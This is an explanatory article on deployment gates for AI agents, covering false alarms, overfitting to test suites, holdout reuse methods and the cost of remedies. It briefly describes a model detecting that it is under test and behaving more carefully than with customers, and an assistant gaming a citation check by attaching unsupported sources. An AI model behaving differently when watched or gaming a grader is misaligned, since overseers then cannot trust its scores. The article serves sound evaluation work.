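Suppose refund escapes average four a month. Even if the search and everything else stay the same, about 11% of months will have seven or more. If all four categories have that average, an alarm set at seven would produce about five false alarms a year, while one set at ten would produce about one every two and a half years. This assumes that escapes are independent. One bug can cause twenty failures in an afternoon, so the team should count each cause once, both in the average and in the new month.

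If the number of escapes exceeds the alarm level, something has probably changed. The team can then compare each escape with the suite to find out what.

| What the team finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A matching case passes in most trials and fails in a few | Chance, or too few trials |
| The real tool responded differently from the simulated one | An outdated simulated tool |
| The agent makes the same mistake in the suite, and the grader passes it | A faulty or outdated grader |
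| The agent did what the case requires | An outdated policy |
| No case resembles the request | New traffic, or an old gap in the suite |
| A similar case failed before release, and someone signed an exception | A routine exception |

The idle-session bug in Claude Code would probably count as one of the gaps. If most of the month's escapes have the same explanation, the team knows what to repair first. If they are scattered and mostly match the first row, bad luck is more plausible.

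### A gate that has become too strict

A gate that keeps every old rule can also drift, becoming stricter without anyone deciding it should, until it blocks good releases. If every case must pass and an agent passes each one 99.9% of the time, it passes all the cases in a 200-case suite in about 82% of runs, but in only 45% of runs when the suite has 800 cases.

Agents fail some cases because they behave better than the test writers expected. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, which got the customer a better result but failed the test as written. An airline may not want its agent to use loopholes, so the owner of the policy has to decide whether the case or the agent is wrong. Other cases are faulty. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had some tasks that asked agents to reach a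 stated score while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost points.

The simplest check is to run the baseline through the gate as if it were a new candidate. If a version that serves customers well fails two times out of five, the gate will probably block many good candidates too. The team should also read the evidence behind each block and record whether the cause was a real regression, chance variation, a broken case or an obsolete rule.

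Escape counts don't include the cost of blocking a good release. If a candidate would prevent 30 wrong refunds a week at $60 each, a false alarm that delays it by three weeks costs $5,400. Retiring obsolete cases through the usual review makes such delays less common.

Zero-tolerance rules need the same attention. Each should state the harm it prevents and why that harm can't be undone. For example, once the retailer can restore deleted accounts for 30 days, the zero-tolerance rule could cover only permanent removal, and ordinary deletions could have a strict accuracy threshold instead.

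## How a system overfits to its gate

A system overfits to its gate when it improves on the gate's cases but not on similar new ones. This happens even when nobody cheats, because developers learn something about the cases from each blocked release and use that knowledge to build or choose the next version.

Suppose the gate blocks a version of the retailer's agent that fails 4 of the 41 account-closure cases. The developers read those four transcripts and edit the instructions. The next version fails two cases, so they read those too, and the third version passes all 41. Some of what they learned applies to customers in general, such as that people often say "close" when they mean the conversation, not the account. The rest applies only to those transcripts. A score of 41 out of 41 doesn't show how much of the improvement will carry over to other customers.

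Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when someone chooses what to test next based on earlier results from the same data. A random set of cases gives an unbiased estimate of a version's accuracy only if the developers built that version without using results from those cases. After the first blocked release, developers have usually used those results to build the next version.

### How the cases shape the agent

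One sentence in an agent's instructions is often enough to overfit it to the gate. After the agent wrongly deleted the account, a developer might add, "If a customer says 'you can close this now', don't delete the account." The agent then passes the test case but may still delete the account of a customer who writes "feel free to close it out". An instruction to ask for confirmation before any deletion would protect both customers, but the suite gives the two edits the same score.

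Automatic prompt optimizers can do this much faster. They run the agent on a set of cases, rewrite its instructions and keep the versions that do best. Song uses an optimizer called GEPA, in which a model reads the details of each failure before proposing new wording. According to Song, GEPA outperforms reinforcement learning, which learns from scores alone, and needs far fewer runs. The details make each run more informative, but they also give the optimizer more case-specific material to copy into the instructions.

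Song keeps a rewritten prompt only if it does at least as well on every family of scenarios, does better on at least one, and leads to no prohibited actions. These conditions prevent the optimizer from trading safety for accuracy, but it can still overfit by meeting them with wording that works only on the cases it has seen.

Luck also inflates the winning prompt's score. Suppose an optimizer tries 100 prompts that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 90%. If their results are independent, the best of them will score about 95% on 200 cases, but less than 91% on 10,000. Similar prompts tend to pass the same cases, so the real inflation is smaller.

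*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for a related problem in programs that tune the settings of conventional machine learning models and found none in about 60% of runs. Prompt optimizers may well do worse because, unlike programs that adjust a few numerical settings, they can write a case's details straight into the instructions.

A team can also train the model on data that resembles the suite, but the benefit can be narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the destructive-action test that matched its training, but did worse than its predecessor at undoing its own changes while preserving the user's work. The models may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove overfitting, but a gate with only the first test would have shown a clear improvement.

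Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it does with customers. Simulated environments contain many clues, such as order numbers that count up from 1 or customers who write unusually long messages. Signs that a model has detected a test, like those OpenAI reported in GPT-6.2 Astra, don't establish that it behaves differently, so the retailer would need to compare its behaviour in the suite and in production. If the agent asks for confirmation before 99% of deletions in the suite but only 93% in production, possible explanations include test detection and differences in the requests.

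Keeping some cases secret from developers doesn't solve this problem, because the secret cases run in the same simulated environment. A better check is to replay production conversations in which the agent failed. If the unchanged agent behaves well in nearly every trial, either the replay has left out the cause of the failure or the agent is responding to the test environment.

### The reusable holdout

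A holdout is data that developers set aside to check their work. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how quickly a holdout can lose its value. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time.

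The simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to correlate with the label in the training data, and kept those that showed the same pattern in the holdout. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the variables, the holdout score was no longer a reliable measure of accuracy on new data.

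Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the holdout. For each query, it compares the training result with the holdout result. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training result, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

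With a threshold of four percentage points, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 of the numbers did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The retailer could apply the same idea by showing developers everything about its ordinary suite, but telling them about a protected set only when the agent does much worse on it. But it couldn't claim the mathematical guarantee. Under the proof's constants, answering 32 questions to within ten points, with a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one, takes about 1.2 million cases. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, and used looser settings in their experiments.

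### The Ladder

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, ranks entrants on a public leaderboard during a competition and uses separate data for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant can raise the public score without learning anything about the problem. The entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set matches the hidden answers to the public questions slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The resulting answers score well on the public questions but no better than guessing on the others.

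Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Most random submissions therefore reveal very little. In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows far more slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

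In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two sets of results. For the retailer's candidate that fixed 12 of 166 cases and broke 3, that margin is about four cases, so its net gain of nine would count as an improvement.

The Ladder tracks the best score so far, and returns the same result for a version that ties with the baseline as for one that is much worse. In this respect it is a poor fit for a deployment gate, because a retailer that switches to a cheaper model may only want to know that quality hasn't fallen. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples, which is a problem for small suites.

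### How many releases a suite can support

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model and limits adaptive reuse of the test set. The system calculates how many test cases the team needs for a planned number of releases, and notifies the team when those releases are used up and a new test set is needed. The developers can then use the old set for their own work.

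The calculation starts with one version and *n* randomly drawn cases. The chance that the measured accuracy is too high by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²*n*). If the estimate has to hold for *M* possible versions at once, with a total failure chance of δ, the team needs

*n* = ln(*M* ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Suppose the team wants an error of at most 5 points over 32 releases, with a 0.001 chance of failure. If nobody uses the results to guide later versions, *M* is 32. If developers learn whether each version passed, *M* is 2^32, because each of the 2^32 possible sequences of results could lead them to build something different.

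| How the team uses the test set | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One release | 1,382 |
| 32 releases, results withheld from developers | 2,075 |
| 32 releases, developers learn pass or fail | 5,818 |
| 32 releases, a new set for each | About 66,400 |

A team that lets developers see the results therefore needs about 2.8 times as many cases. To measure the difference between a candidate and its baseline with the same precision, it needs 8,854 cases if it withholds the results and 23,826 if it doesn't.

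Most agent suites have far fewer cases than this. The suite for Maiorano's marketing assistant had at most 133, and the retailer's has 200. With 200 cases and the same failure chance, the formula allows an error of up to 13 points for a single release and up to 27 points over 32 releases with pass-or-fail results. If the retailer accepts an error of 10 points and a 5% failure chance, its 200 cases support only one release whose result developers can see.

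The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error will usually be smaller. But two of its assumptions are too favorable to the retailer. It treats the cases as a random sample of what the agent will face, although the team based many of them on failures. It also assumes that developers learn only whether a version passed, but they see the result of each of the 200 cases and can read the transcripts.

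Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. That rate suits images or short texts. If an agent case takes 30 minutes to write and check, 5,818 cases would take about 2,900 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

A deployment gate can't hide its results from developers, because they can see whether their version shipped. As a compromise, Renggli and colleagues propose telling developers each result but replacing the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then, every result has been "fail", so only one sequence of results is possible at each step, and 2,075 cases are enough for up to 32 attempts. This requires few new test sets if versions rarely pass, but a team that releases every second candidate would need one every few weeks.

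They also ran the system on eight successive versions of a program that identified emotions in messages, using 5,509 test items that the developer hadn't seen. The developer would have wanted the eighth version, but the system selected the seventh. This choice was consistent with how accuracy on the unseen items had changed across versions.

### What reused public test sets show

If the worst case were typical, public test sets that researchers have reused for years should show severe overfitting. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new photographs for CIFAR-10, a popular set of small labelled images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, but newer and more accurate models lost less. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, those models should have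 lost the most, because researchers had chosen them after years of testing on the same images.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the test to ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Accuracy fell again, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The paper attributes this to the new images being slightly harder. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* reports that Roelofs and colleagues studied repeated testing in Kaggle competitions in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

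There are exceptions. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team fell from first place on the public leaderboard to eighth in the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several competitions chosen for having the largest gaps between public and private scores. They are evidence that serious overfitting happens, but not that it is common.

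Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because researchers in effect follow the Ladder algorithm when they use a test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best.

This reassurance probably doesn't apply to a small suite whose failures developers fix one at a time. Machine learning test sets usually contain at least 10,000 examples, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), so fixing one example changes the score by at most 0.01 percentage points. In a suite of 200 cases, one fix changes it by half a percentage point. Image researchers also mostly changed general methods, which affect the results on thousands of images, whereas a developer editing an agent's instructions can mention the exact phrase that caused one failure.

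None of these studies measured a suite that grows as production failures are added, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The closest comparison is the team in the Higgs competition, which also made repeated adjustments in response to particular test results.

### Diagnosing a gap

The most direct check is to run the agent on fresh cases that nobody has used to improve it. Suppose it passes 196 of the 200 gate cases, or 98%, and 89 of 100 fresh cases that the team wrote to be equally hard. The gap is nine points, with a standard error of

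√(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 200 + 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 100) ≈ 3.3 points

The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 15 points, and the Wilson method gives about 3 to 17. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The fresh cases may be harder than the team intended. Recht and colleagues carefully copied the original procedure and saw drops of about the same size, which they didn't attribute to overfitting. The retailer can run an older version of the system on both sets to see how the gap has changed.

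| Version | Gate cases passed | Fresh cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 87% |
| 8 (current) | 98% | 89% |

Between these versions, the agent gained eight points on the gate but only two on the fresh cases, which suggests overfitting. In the ImageNet study, the gains carried over in full. The comparison between versions is slightly unfair to version 4, because the team wrote some of the gate cases from that version's failures. This lowers its gate score and makes the gap between its gate and fresh-case scores look smaller.

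The team should therefore also test an agent that it has never tuned on the suite, such as one built on another company's model with plain instructions. If that agent scores about the same on both sets, the fresh cases probably aren't harder.

The 11 failed transcripts may settle whether the agent overfit to the gate. If the agent fails a fresh request to "close it out" but passes the gate case with "close this now", someone has probably patched the agent for that wording without fixing the cause. If most of the failures involve situations that the suite doesn't cover, the agent may never have had the skill to handle them.

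### Does a falling pass rate rule out overfitting?

Maiorano argues that the marketing assistant's falling pass rate is inconsistent with overfitting, because the rate should have stayed level or risen if the team had designed cases for the assistant to pass.

That is reasonable evidence that the team wasn't adding only easy cases, but it is little help in judging whether developers fitted the assistant to the cases already in the suite. Suppose the assistant passes all 59 cases in the original suite but would pass only 85% of similar new ones. If the team adds 74 such cases, the assistant passes about 63 of them, and its total falls from 100% to 122 out of 133, or 92%. The new cases are no harder than the old ones, so the pass rate falls because the assistant had overfitted to the old ones.

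Maiorano's log doesn't contain enough detail to tell whether this happened. On three occasions, the team added 18 or more cases at once, for a total of 72. The first runs after these additions had 5, 7 and 6 failures, or 18 in all. The published totals don't separate old cases from new ones, so the assistant could have passed anywhere from 54 of the 72 new cases (75%) to all of them at the first attempt. Even a rate of 75% could mean only that the new cases were harder.

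Maiorano also divides the suite into four tiers, including ordinary requests and attacks, to keep easy cases from dominating it. This improves the mix of topics, but developers can overfit to 30 attacks as easily as to 30 ordinary requests. They can also overfit to a grader. Maiorano acknowledges that the check for cited evidence, the only measure that blocked any release, can be gamed because it detects signs of a citation. An assistant could learn to attach a source to every answer, even when the source doesn't support the answer.

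Maiorano agrees that distinguishing the effect of harder cases from that of a worse system would take controlled experiments with a fixed test set. A test for overfitting would also need variants of the original 59 questions. If the final version passed the originals much more often than the variants, and the first version didn't, the developers had probably fitted the assistant to the exact questions.

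### What the remedies cost

Suppose a new case takes the retailer two hours to write and check, and a variant of an existing case takes 15 minutes.

| Remedy | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A protected holdout of 100 cases | 200 hours each time the team replaces it | Expensive to keep fresh |
| 100 variants of existing cases | 25 hours for each new batch | Covers only known kinds of failure |
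| Scoring fresh failures before developers see them | Almost none | Few cases, and not a random sample |
| Hiding detailed results | None | Makes failures harder to repair |

A protected holdout gives the clearest answer if the team keeps it secret and replaces it regularly. If the retailer releases every two weeks and replaces all 100 cases each quarter, the holdout takes about 33 hours per release.

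Song recommends replacing cases one at a time. When someone inspects a protected case to debug a change, it moves to the regression suite and a new case takes its place. This takes less work, but it can inflate the score because developers mostly inspect failures. Suppose the agent always passes 89 of the 100 cases and fails the other 11. If the team replaces only those 11, the unchanged agent will pass about 10 of the replacements and score about 99%. The team should therefore replace some randomly chosen passing cases at the same rate, or replace the whole set at once.

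Song also adds each repaired failure to the set that decides the release, although developers have already worked on those cases. They help catch failures that return, but the team should report the score on these cases separately, because only cases that nobody has seen measure how well the agent handles new ones.

Testing variants of the original cases is an easier way to find narrow patches. A script can change the names, amounts and wording before every run, so an instruction that depends on one exact sentence stops helping. The team should keep the original cases too, since a variant may remove the detail that caused the failure.

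Testing a candidate on fresh production failures takes almost no extra work, because the team will turn them into cases anyway. The team needs to freeze the next candidate before developers see the failures and run it on them before making any repairs. If it passes 12 of 20, some of its improvements carry over to problems that nobody patched. With only 20 cases, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the team should pool results from several releases. Like any set built from failures, these cases don't measure the agent's overall accuracy.

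The retailer can run variants and fresh failures at every release and save the full holdout for a quarterly check. Between those checks, it can limit what developers learn from the holdout, much as Thresholdout does. For example, it might tell them only when the holdout score is more than eight points below the ordinary suite's score. If the agent's true pass rate is 95% on both sets, this rule will raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. But it will detect a true gap of nine points only about 60% of the time, and developers won't know which cases caused the gap.

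A breach of a zero-tolerance rule is an exception, because somebody has to read the full record and the developers need to know what happened. Once the developers have seen the case, it belongs in the regression suite.
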